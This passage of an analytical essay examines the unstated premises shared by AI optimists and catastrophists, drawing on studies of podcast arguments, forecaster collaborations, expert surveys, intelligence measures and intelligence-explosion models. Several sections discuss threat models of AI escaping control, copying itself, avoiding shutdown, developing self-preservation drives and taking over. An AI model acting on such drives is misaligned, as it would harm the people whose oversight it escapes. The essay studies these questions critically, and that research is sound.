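Some of these premises are more tacit than others. Bostrom argued at length that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, but spent less effort on whether a mind can be divided into intelligence and goals at all. Writers often state the link between intelligence and power openly. Amadori and colleagues quote *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and others, which compares a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Optimists and catastrophists both forecast self-improvement, but they less often defend the step from "AI will speed up AI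 research" to "the gains won't run out".

### What podcast guests leave out

A reader who starts with a list of premises will tend to find them. Koçak and colleagues started without one and analyzed all but two of the first 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Its interviews typically last two or three hours. Two language models separately summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then rewrote the summaries as conclusions with numbered premises. A third model compared the two versions and decided on the final one. The models sorted the premises into present or past facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgments. They also marked whether the guest had stated each premise or the models had added it to complete the argument.

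This produced 1,943 conclusions, and the arguments for 76% of them contained at least one premise that the guest had not stated. Guests left unstated 42.5% of their value premises, 39.7% of their definitions and about a third of their claims about causes, but only about 9% of their facts and 5% of their forecasts. Koçak and colleagues suggest that people omit values and definitions because they consider them uncontroversial or self-evident. Fleck would have predicted this, but a more mundane explanation is that some values are obvious from context, so a guest who describes the end of the world doesn't need to say that it would be bad.

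The 76% is also weaker evidence about deep assumptions than it seems, because many of the premises the models supplied are small. In an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, they added the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. In one by Andreessen, they added that it is an extraordinary claim that AI will destroy humanity. Both premises fill local gaps in the logic, and neither resembles anything in the table.

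The models identified no missing premises in the argument by Yudkowsky that Koçak and colleagues compare with Andreessen's. Yet one of its stated premises is that an escaped AI can improve itself until it is "smart enough to kill everyone". This assumes that such a level of smartness exists and that reaching it would be sufficient. Perhaps the models missed this because they learned language from people who talk the same way, though that is only a guess. A method that looks for missing sentences won't find a premise contained in the wording of a stated sentence.

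### Where optimists and pessimists contradict each other

Koçak and colleagues then looked for the points where arguments about extinction disagree. Of 209 conclusions, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The models paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs by the same speaker, and checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. They classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as inconsistent.

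Within these pairs, the models searched for premises that contradicted each other. They classed a contradiction as a *root* if it would remain after the others were settled. On average, 40.1% of the roots in a pair were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about facts, and 11.1% about values. Facts and values made up a larger share of all the premises in the guests' arguments, at 38.6% and 16.6%, than of the roots.

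Comparing Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, illustrates the procedure. LeCun thinks people exaggerate the catastrophic risks. He expects superintelligence to come gradually, through systems as smart as a cat and then smarter ones, with engineers adding safeguards as they go. He compares this to turbojets, which became safe through decades of fine-tuning. Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine, and that one failure would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

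The models identified seven contradictions between the two men's positions, three of which were roots. The roots were whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, whether good AIs could undo the damage done by rogue ones, and whether people's record of always finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt. The models did not classify the quarrel over turbojets and perpetual motion as a root, on the grounds that it would disappear if the two men agreed about how gradually AI will improve.

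Both men treat extinction as unacceptable, and they mostly agree about what AI can do now. In these passages, both also assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence is possible, which is reasonable when they are talking to each other's audience.

Koçak and colleagues recorded contradictions, but the absence of a contradiction doesn't show that two guests agreed, because neither may have thought about the matter. The best reply to this objection comes from another debate in the same interviews, about AI companions, where value judgments made up about 30% of the roots. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes companion software, cited users who felt less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute this but objected that contact with a real person is worth more. The method can therefore detect conflicts of values. However, the companionship debate is small, and the excess of value disagreements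 in it could be due to chance.

The other weakness is that language models supplied the missing premises. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented, and accepted 196 without reservation. An earlier version had done worse. But the students worked from summaries that the models had written, and nobody asked the guests whether they accepted the premises attributed to them. Fleck would not have trusted the guests' answers, but they would still have been useful.

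### Optimists who reject the premises

Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments about extinction by the causes they appeal to, and several of the optimistic groups contradict the premises that both camps supposedly share. In the largest of these groups, ten speakers saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Eight said that the danger lies in human misuse, since AI has no will of its own. Five said that AI lacks the urge to survive or dominate because people design it, whereas natural selection gave us those urges. One denied that intelligence accelerates its own growth, arguing that science needs exponentially more resources just to make steady progress. Some pessimists don't rely on the premises either. Seven feared that a few governments or companies would use AI to control everyone else, which could happen even if AI had no desires.

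An "optimist" in this study is anyone whose conclusion about extinction is reassuring. Most of these people fall outside the optimist camp as defined at the start. The clearest case is the ten who saw no path to superintelligence when they were interviewed. Some of them may have changed their minds since, as the recordings go back to 2018, when this was easier to say than it is now.

That definition excludes them, but it risks being circular, like defining syphilis as the disease that mercury cures. If rejecting a shared premise disqualifies someone as an optimist, no podcast could ever count against the thesis that optimists share it. A fair test needs people who qualify as optimists whether or not they accept the premise.

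LeCun probably qualifies, since he expects superintelligence and has spent his career working towards more capable machines. He denies that such machines would want to dominate anyone, and so rejects a large part of what catastrophists believe about them. But he also expects engineers to give them objectives and safeguards, including obedience to humans, and expects good AIs to help against rogue ones. He is still describing minds that have goals and act to some extent on their own, so he is at best a partial counterexample.

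### Forecasters who could not persuade each other

People who leave their real disagreements unstated on a podcast might state them when they have weeks to argue and a reason to be clear. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute tried this twice. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first attempt, a tournament between specialists and *superforecasters*, generalists with an unusually good record of prediction. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither side had moved the other much.

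The second attempt, in April and May 2023, was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of those who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk was getting after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

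The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, which is closer agreement than outsiders might have expected. But the groups disagreed about what would follow. Some sceptics argued that an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and the two sides differed over whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI. So at least some sceptics noticed the premise that intelligence confers power and did not fully accept it.

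Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The median sceptic named a year at all, which is at least as striking as the four-century gap. Most sceptics seem to have accepted that AI would eventually become a force of its own, and to have disagreed only about the date. They may also have been going along with the question's wording, which compares AI to a species.

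Much of the groups' remaining disagreement concerned how to reason about the future in general. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The best question the participants devised was whether testers would find by 2030 that an AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

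Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. This sounds like the behavior of a thought collective, though Rosenberg and colleagues prefer the explanation that people would take a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence.

The study had only 22 participants, so most of these figures could shift if a few people changed their answers. Staff at Open Philanthropy and people in the effective altruism community suggested the members of the worried group, so the group's agreement partly reflects how its members were recruited. The sceptics were not accelerationists, and several said that even a 1% risk was far too high. The study therefore compares catastrophists with cautious generalists and provides little evidence about people who want superintelligence quickly.

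### Tools and agents

A survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closer to those people because it included a question about when people should build artificial general intelligence. Field defined this as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The 111 respondents had graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning, and they also rated how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

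The answers fell into two loose clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives of its own. Overall, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives, while 51% agreed that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control.

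People who wanted AI sooner tended to see it as a tool. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who wanted it "soon" gave the claim that we can always switch AI off an average rating of 3.4, while those who never wanted it built gave it 1.8. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that both camps regard AI as a separate being with goals. It would be stronger if Field had separated people who only want such AI from those who also expect it, because 42% of all respondents thought it too far away to worry about.

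There are other reasons for caution. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the ten or so safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. The clusters are also looser than their names suggest. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and with a correlation of 0.25, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

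Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and those who knew it less tended to be less worried. But worried people may read more about what worries them. Field also had each respondent read a short text, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article, and their opinions hardly changed.

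Most of the respondents had heard little or nothing of instrumental convergence, yet about half believed that advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves. They must have got the idea from outside the technical literature. Two guests in the interviews that Koçak and colleagues studied blamed a century of fiction about robot takeovers. If the guests are right, optimists and catastrophists may have picked up this picture of a machine's mind from a much larger thought collective that includes nearly everyone who has seen a film about a robot.

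## Intelligence as a single quantity that confers power

Optimists and catastrophists both speak of intelligence as something a mind can have more or less of, and both expect a mind with more of it to get more of what it wants. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Intelligence might be a single quantity and still confer little power, as is the case for many clever people.

Andreessen's manifesto makes both claims for the optimists. It calls intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress", according to Miessler's *Extracted Wisdom*, and Fortune quotes its promise of "an intelligence takeoff". But Andreessen also names two cornerstone resources, intelligence and energy, or ideas "and the power to make them real", in a line quoted by The Free Market Futurist, so he doesn't think ideas are enough by themselves. He also calls the market economy a form of intelligence, and a market is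 hard to place on a scale that has mice at the bottom.

Catastrophists often draw intelligence as a line, with small animals at one end, humans further along and superintelligence far beyond them, as Bostrom does in *Superintelligence*. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky complained that people picture the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Once a mouse and a chimpanzee are added, the two humans are very close together. A machine moving along this line would seem stupid for a long time and then pass all of humanity almost at once. Catastrophists also use the comparison between species to link intelligence with power. Bostrom points out that gorillas are stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on what humans decide to do.

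### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave the most exact version of the claim that intelligence is one quantity. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through the definitions that psychologists and other experts had proposed, and settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

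$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent, π, is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses what to do next. An environment, μ, is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a chess opponent or a pair of tossed coins whose outcome it must guess. The rewards define the agent's goal. V, which can't exceed 1, is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The sum runs over E, the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.

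There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight. The total, Υ, is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. Someone who meets the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. A longer formula also fits these four numbers and gives 58, but an examiner would not accept that answer. A good test should therefore reward agents, on average, for choosing simple explanations, even though these are sometimes wrong.

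Legg and Hutter illustrate how intelligence can fail with the example of a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. He hands over the note if the answer is yes and pockets it if the answer is no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent person would say yes, but this time the man pulls out a gun and shoots them. A less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter therefore treat intelligence as a tendency to succeed, which can still fail in any single case.

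IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score from the formula because it excelled in one environment that carries little weight and could do nothing in the others.

Nobody can calculate the score of a real agent, because no program can compute K in general. The formula is still useful because it shows that anyone who turns performance at many tasks into one number has to decide how much each task counts.

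### Why the ranking depends on the weights

Suppose agent A scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.2 in another, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the first environment has a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, A has the higher weighted average, 0.69 to 0.62. If both have a weight of 0.5, B leads by 0.70 to 0.55. B overtakes A when the weight of the first environment falls below about 0.64, although neither agent's abilities have changed.

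In Fleck's terms, the weights are an active element and the scores are passive. Chemists also had to choose a number for oxygen, but oxygen remained nearly sixteen times as heavy as hydrogen whatever number they chose. Choosing different weights, however, changes which agent scores highest.

Legg and Hutter used simplicity to set the weights so that they wouldn't have to choose them by hand. But K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the choice of programming language, or strictly on the *reference machine*, the idealized computer that runs the program. They replied that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for any reasonable machine. But because K is in the exponent, a difference of only 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

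Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how serious this problem could be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They studied AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it and the test use the same reference machine.

AIXI can be given a machine on which a very short program describes a world where everything behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but any other action brings zero reward forever. AIXI then starts by assigning this world a high probability. It does nothing unless the expected reward from doing nothing is close to zero, and because it never acts, it never gets evidence that the world is different. With a bad enough machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original test.

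The same method works on the test itself. Any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores just short of the maximum under some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

They admit that their machines are contrived, and a defender could ask for a natural one. They describe one serious attempt to find one, which failed because the mathematical object it needed doesn't exist. Another idea is to allow only machines that a standard machine can easily imitate, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI does better if it explores more. More exploration would help an agent that is too cautious to act, but it wouldn't determine which test to use.

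*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One reason to reject it is that the resulting formula gives most of its weight to very simple environments and almost none to anything as complicated as a hospital, so an AI would get almost no credit for being able to cure malaria.

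The weights don't matter if one agent does better in every environment. An agent C that scored 0.95 in both environments would beat A and B on any weighting, and this may be all that people mean when they call a superintelligence smarter than us. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent beats another in this way across all computable environments. For every agent, some environment rewards what it does and punishes whatever its rival does differently.

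Nobody worries about those environments, but leaving them out means choosing which tasks count. Catastrophists would probably list science, strategy, hacking and persuasion, and optimists science, medicine and business. The lists overlap a good deal, which may be why the two camps rarely ask each other who chose the tasks.

### Many kinds of mind

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, rejects the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a single line. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) compares this idea to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Biologists now draw a branching disk with every living species on the rim, because bacteria have been evolving for as long as we have. Kelly doubts that anyone could rank a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do.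 Kelly sees a mind as a bundle of many abilities and considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

Kelly also argues from engineering that nobody can optimize every dimension at once. He expects a machine that does everything to be like a Swiss army knife, outperformed at each job by specialized machines. This was a reasonable guess in 2017, but general language models have since replaced specialized programs for translation and many other tasks.

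In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence depends on its situation, and that a brain is good at the problems of the body and surroundings it grew up with. A human brain in the body of an octopus would probably not survive long on the seabed. Children who grow up without human company don't develop ordinary human abilities, and most of what an educated adult can do depends on language, books, tools and other people.

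Chollet's argument works well against the idea of a brilliant mind that needs nothing from outside, but less well against language models. Although their physical form is unlike ours, they learn from the books and conversations in which Chollet locates much of our intelligence.

As Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Chollet also argued in 2019 that AI tests measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data, and that skill doesn't imply any general ability to reason. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, and devised visual puzzles that were easy for most people but nearly impossible for the AI of the time. But learning efficiency is still a quantity, and to measure it someone still has to choose what the system must learn.

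### What AI test scores have in common

If Kelly were entirely right, knowing how well an AI does at one kind of task would tell us little about how it does at others. Psychologists have studied the same question in humans since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single statistical factor, called *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a real capacity in the brain or just a summary of many overlapping ones.

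AI systems show a similar pattern. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 tests rank AI models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests rank the models identically. Tests in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as well as tests in the same category, with medians of 0.68 and 0.79.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave each of 179 AI models a single number for its capability and each of 38 tests a single number for its difficulty. They predict a model's score on a test from the gap between the two numbers. If the numbers are equal, the model should score 50%. Its score should approach 100% as its capability rises above the test's difficulty, and zero as it falls below. They assumed that a single number could capture a model's capability, and remark that this is "of course not the case".

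It still does surprisingly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on tests with more than 40 recorded scores. That figure somewhat overstates its accuracy, because Ho and colleagues fitted the capability numbers to the same scores. But the numbers also predicted well how long a task each model could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The exceptions make sense too. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at coding and worse on a test with images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the images.

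Much of this agreement can be explained by general improvement over time. Among children aged three to fifteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. AI models also get better at nearly everything from one year to the next, so a comparison of models from 2019 to 2025 will show high correlations between abilities even if those abilities have little to do with each other. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures.

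Krakauer tried to avoid the problem by comparing models from the same period. Among models from March 2023 to March 2024, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation on four tests. From September 2024, when companies began to release models trained to reason at length before answering, it accounted for only 64%. This could mean that AI abilities have begun to vary more independently, but the later figure comes from only four models. With four models there can be at most three factors, so the largest would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

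Other analyses have found different numbers of factors. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large factor and a doubtful second one, which it named after Claude because it combined strength at carrying out tasks on a computer with weakness at vision. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions studies that found one, two and three factors, and attributes the differences partly to overly narrow sets of tests.

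So a single number ranks existing AI models fairly sensibly, which is better than Kelly's argument would suggest. It works less well for comparing models with people, because most people do well on Chollet's puzzles and badly on doctoral-level science questions, while language models have tended to do the opposite.

A ranking also doesn't show how far apart its items are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares capability scores to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Yudkowsky's line puts the village idiot and Einstein close together and the chimpanzee much further away, which is justified only if someone has measured both gaps. The drawing is therefore not evidence for his forecast that AI would pass quickly through the human range, though the forecast may have been right.

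### Brains, tools and whales

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but argue that the concern should be power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People have gained enormous power with little change in their biology. Narayanan and Kapoor consider us already superintelligent compared with our ancestors before technology, because we have better knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who have its help.

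Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with catastrophists about where to intervene. Catastrophists mostly assume that a sufficiently capable AI will get power whatever anyone does, so everything depends on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from getting power, for instance by restricting what they can access. They expect the slow adoption of new technology to leave time for this.

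*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply that the blogger Scott Alexander wrote for the AI Futures Project, a group that expects superintelligence within years. It borrows from a not entirely serious 2017 paper that uses the standard arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is obviously larger than a human, even though size has several dimensions and some comparisons are unclear. A snake forty feet long and six inches wide is longer than a person but thinner, and it is hard to say what a hot-air balloon weighs. In the same way, Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was smarter than Einstein.

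This is a convincing answer to Kelly, but it is much weaker evidence that intelligence confers power. A blue whale is far larger than the crew of a whaling ship, and it still loses. A catastrophist will say the crew win because they are smarter, but they also have a ship, harpoons and thousands of years of other people's inventions. A whaler alone in the water could do the whale no harm. We can't use comparisons between species to work out how much of our power comes from our brains and how much from our tools, because the only species with our brains also has our tools.

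A second reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), asks where the tools came from if not from intelligence. The question is fair, though that intelligence belonged to a great many people over a very long time. The reply also addresses the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that the most powerful people in the world are not the smartest. It answers that powerful people hire the smart ones. That seems to support Patel, since the physicists who built the atomic bomb did not decide where to drop it.

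Narayanan and Kapoor count the AI as part of the human who uses it. One objection is that if every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in its users, AI can never overtake them. A more informative test would be to remove the person from the team and see whether the results get worse.

In chess, a person and a computer playing as a team could once beat a computer playing alone. Garry Kasparov promoted games between such teams after he lost to Deep Blue in 1997, and argued that they could beat the strongest computer. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by about 2013 the person added nothing to the team's play. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about chess but think it is a special case because it rewards high-speed calculation, which few real-world tasks do.

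### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor support this view with a testable prediction. They say AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think so much depends on chance that skilled people already forecast about as well as anyone could.

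Alexander agrees that some forecasting error is impossible to remove, but sees no reason why humans should already be at the limit. Humans evolved on the savanna, where nobody needed to make well-calibrated forecasts about elections. An observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but by 2010 individual superforecasters had beaten them, and teams later did better still.

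In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that this misses their point, because they never thought biology sets the limit. Better polls and training improve human forecasts, and research done with AI can too. But they don't think forecasting is like chess, where large amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage. They think a good team with simple tools can already extract nearly all the useful information in the data.

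This prediction is testable if the humans are limited to simple tools, but very hard to refute if they may use whatever AI invents. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournaments between superforecasters and worried specialists. Language models have overtaken the median member of the public but remain about 20% behind superforecasters. On a straight-line projection, they would catch up in mid-2027.

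At least on these figures, events are not already falsifying the prediction, contrary to the reply's conclusion. The models were still behind, and matching human forecasters would not count as outperforming them. The models have improved since these figures came out, so the gap may be smaller now. If they go on to beat teams of superforecasters by a wide margin, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about one of the two examples they chose.

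Even that would say little about power. Superforecasters have been beating pundits for years, and hardly any of them run anything.

The evidence on persuasion is weaker. The same reply cites a controlled experiment from 2025 in which GPT-4, given personal information about the people it debated, persuaded them more often than human opponents did. But people give up nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticized such experiments for requiring too little sacrifice. In one they discuss, the largest sacrifice was donating a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without being persuaded by an AI.

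The reply also mentions suicides after long conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to an AI companion. These alarming cases are much closer to what the prediction describes. But nobody knows what these people would have done otherwise, and the cases include no comparison with skilled human manipulators, who have also led people to their deaths. This half of the prediction remains open until someone runs an ethical version of the experiment, which could be done with modest sums of money, trained salespeople and a current model.

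### Proofs and proteins

Mathematics provides much clearer evidence, because everyone agrees on what counts as success. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that an OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and that recent AI systems have found new proofs for problems on which people had spent years. It also cites an example from biology, where people had reached at most about 40% accuracy in predicting protein structures before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

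AlphaFold is the kind of machine Kelly expected, because it excels at one job and can't do others. The mathematical results are evidence against his view if the models that produced them can also do many other things, as language models generally can.

Both examples are awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. They expected AI to far outperform humans at relatively few real-world tasks, and gave speed as the main reason it could. But as the same reply argues, slowness isn't what held people back with proteins or theorems. Narayanan and Kapoor also can't appeal to unavoidable error in mathematics, because a proof is either right or wrong. Their prediction about elections is unaffected, though, because proving theorems involves none of the luck that makes elections hard to call.

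It is harder to say whether success at proving theorems carries over to other fields. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof, and a system that gets quick, reliable feedback can practise on an endless supply of problems. Medicine has no comparable check. Kelly calls the belief that thinking alone will solve everything "thinkism", and points out that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature. Someone has to do experiments, and their speed is limited by how fast cells age. This part of Kelly's essay has held up much better than his Swiss army knife analogy.

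Solving a problem in geometry doesn't give a person power, though it may help them get a job in a mathematics department. Cryptography is the main exception, because the security of banks and governments depends on certain mathematical problems being hard. Anyone who found an easy way to solve one of those problems could read other people's secrets, and would be powerful until everybody had changed their software.

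## Self-improvement and the expectation of a historic threshold

AI optimists and catastrophists both expect machines that are good at AI research and could therefore work on their own successors. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can't do this. Both groups conclude that such machines will lead to more intelligent ones until history reaches a point after which humans no longer set its course.

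### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good published the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, the machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good added that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Optimists have since written mostly about the prospect of a last invention, while catastrophists have focused on the condition that people can control it.

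I. J. Good's argument does not show that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion", because it gives no reason to think that the gains will not shrink. Suppose every machine designs a better one, but each gain is half the size of the one before. If the first machine's intelligence is 1 and the second's is 1.5, the next two reach 1.75 and 1.875. Every machine surpasses its designer, but none reaches 2.

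*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) describes how both optimists and catastrophists have expected an intelligence explosion. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it to end ageing, pollution and hunger, and to "ultimately turn even death into a soluble problem". Bostrom and, in later life, Yudkowsky expected it to leave one machine in command of the world.

The speed matters to both optimists and catastrophists. An optimist who thinks the threshold is near has a reason to pay a company to freeze their brain, since the company only has to stay in business until machines can revive the brain. If the threshold is centuries away, the money is probably wasted. A catastrophist who doesn't assume an intelligence explosion has to explain why rivals and governments wouldn't react in time, and why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to richer and better-informed descendants.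 Some catastrophists have tried to argue without that assumption. Thorstad mentions an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that relies on hacking, money and social influence rather than a sudden leap, but finds that it gives too little detail about how these would together lead to a catastrophe.

### A model of the explosion

The simplest model of self-improvement is a single equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{\,r}$$

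I is the machine's intelligence, and the left side is the rate at which it improves. The constant c sets the speed at the start, and the exponent r sets how much the intelligence already gained helps with the next gain. With I starting at 1 and c at 0.5 a year, the model gives these values:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
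| 18 months | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 2 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

If r is below 1, intelligence keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. The infinite value means that growth speeds up until something the equation leaves out stops it, not that a machine will become infinitely intelligent.

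After six months the three columns are nearly the same, so early measurements would have to be very accurate to distinguish a modest improvement from an explosion. An exponent just above 1 would be even harder to detect. With r at 1.1, intelligence reaches only 2.87 after two years, and the explosion comes after twenty years.

In Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence*, the machine's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. He supposes that the machine's own effort is proportional to its intelligence and that the difficulty is inversely proportional to it, which makes r equal to 2. With a fixed contribution from human developers added, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

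The exponent r depends on how one measures intelligence. If a machine's intelligence doubles every year, r is 1. Measuring the same machine by its number of doublings instead gives a score that rises by one each year, which makes r equal to 0. In Fleck's terms, the exponent is partly an active element. The explosion depends less on the choice of measure, because a quantity that reaches infinity on a certain date will have doubled infinitely many times by then.

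Thorstad gives an example of how a curve like this can fail. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to the growth of the world's population, and the curve became infinite in 2026. The title of their paper gave the date as Friday, November 13. That day passed last month, and the world's population was a little over eight billion.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he gives five reasons to doubt what is supposed to happen next.

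He begins by arguing that believers need very strong evidence. Many of them expect machines to surpass us by as much as we surpass mice, and ordinary growth doesn't get there quickly. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even with a doubling every two years. This seems right, but people disagree about what counts as ordinary, as the sceptics and the worried forecasters did in Rosenberg and colleagues' study.

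Good ideas also become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Similarly, Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort rose eighteenfold.

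The chip figures support Thorstad less than he thinks. Over those 43 years, doubling every two years multiplied the transistors on a chip by about three million. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common test for whether research could keep accelerating once AI does it. The test divides the growth rate of the results by the growth rate of the research effort, and a ratio above 1 means gains outpace the rising difficulty. (This ratio isn't the exponent in the equation above, but in standard models one exceeds 1 exactly when the other does.) For chips the ratio is about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to rule out an explosion if a chip with twice the transistors could do twice the research. It can't, and Thorstad returns to this in his last reason.

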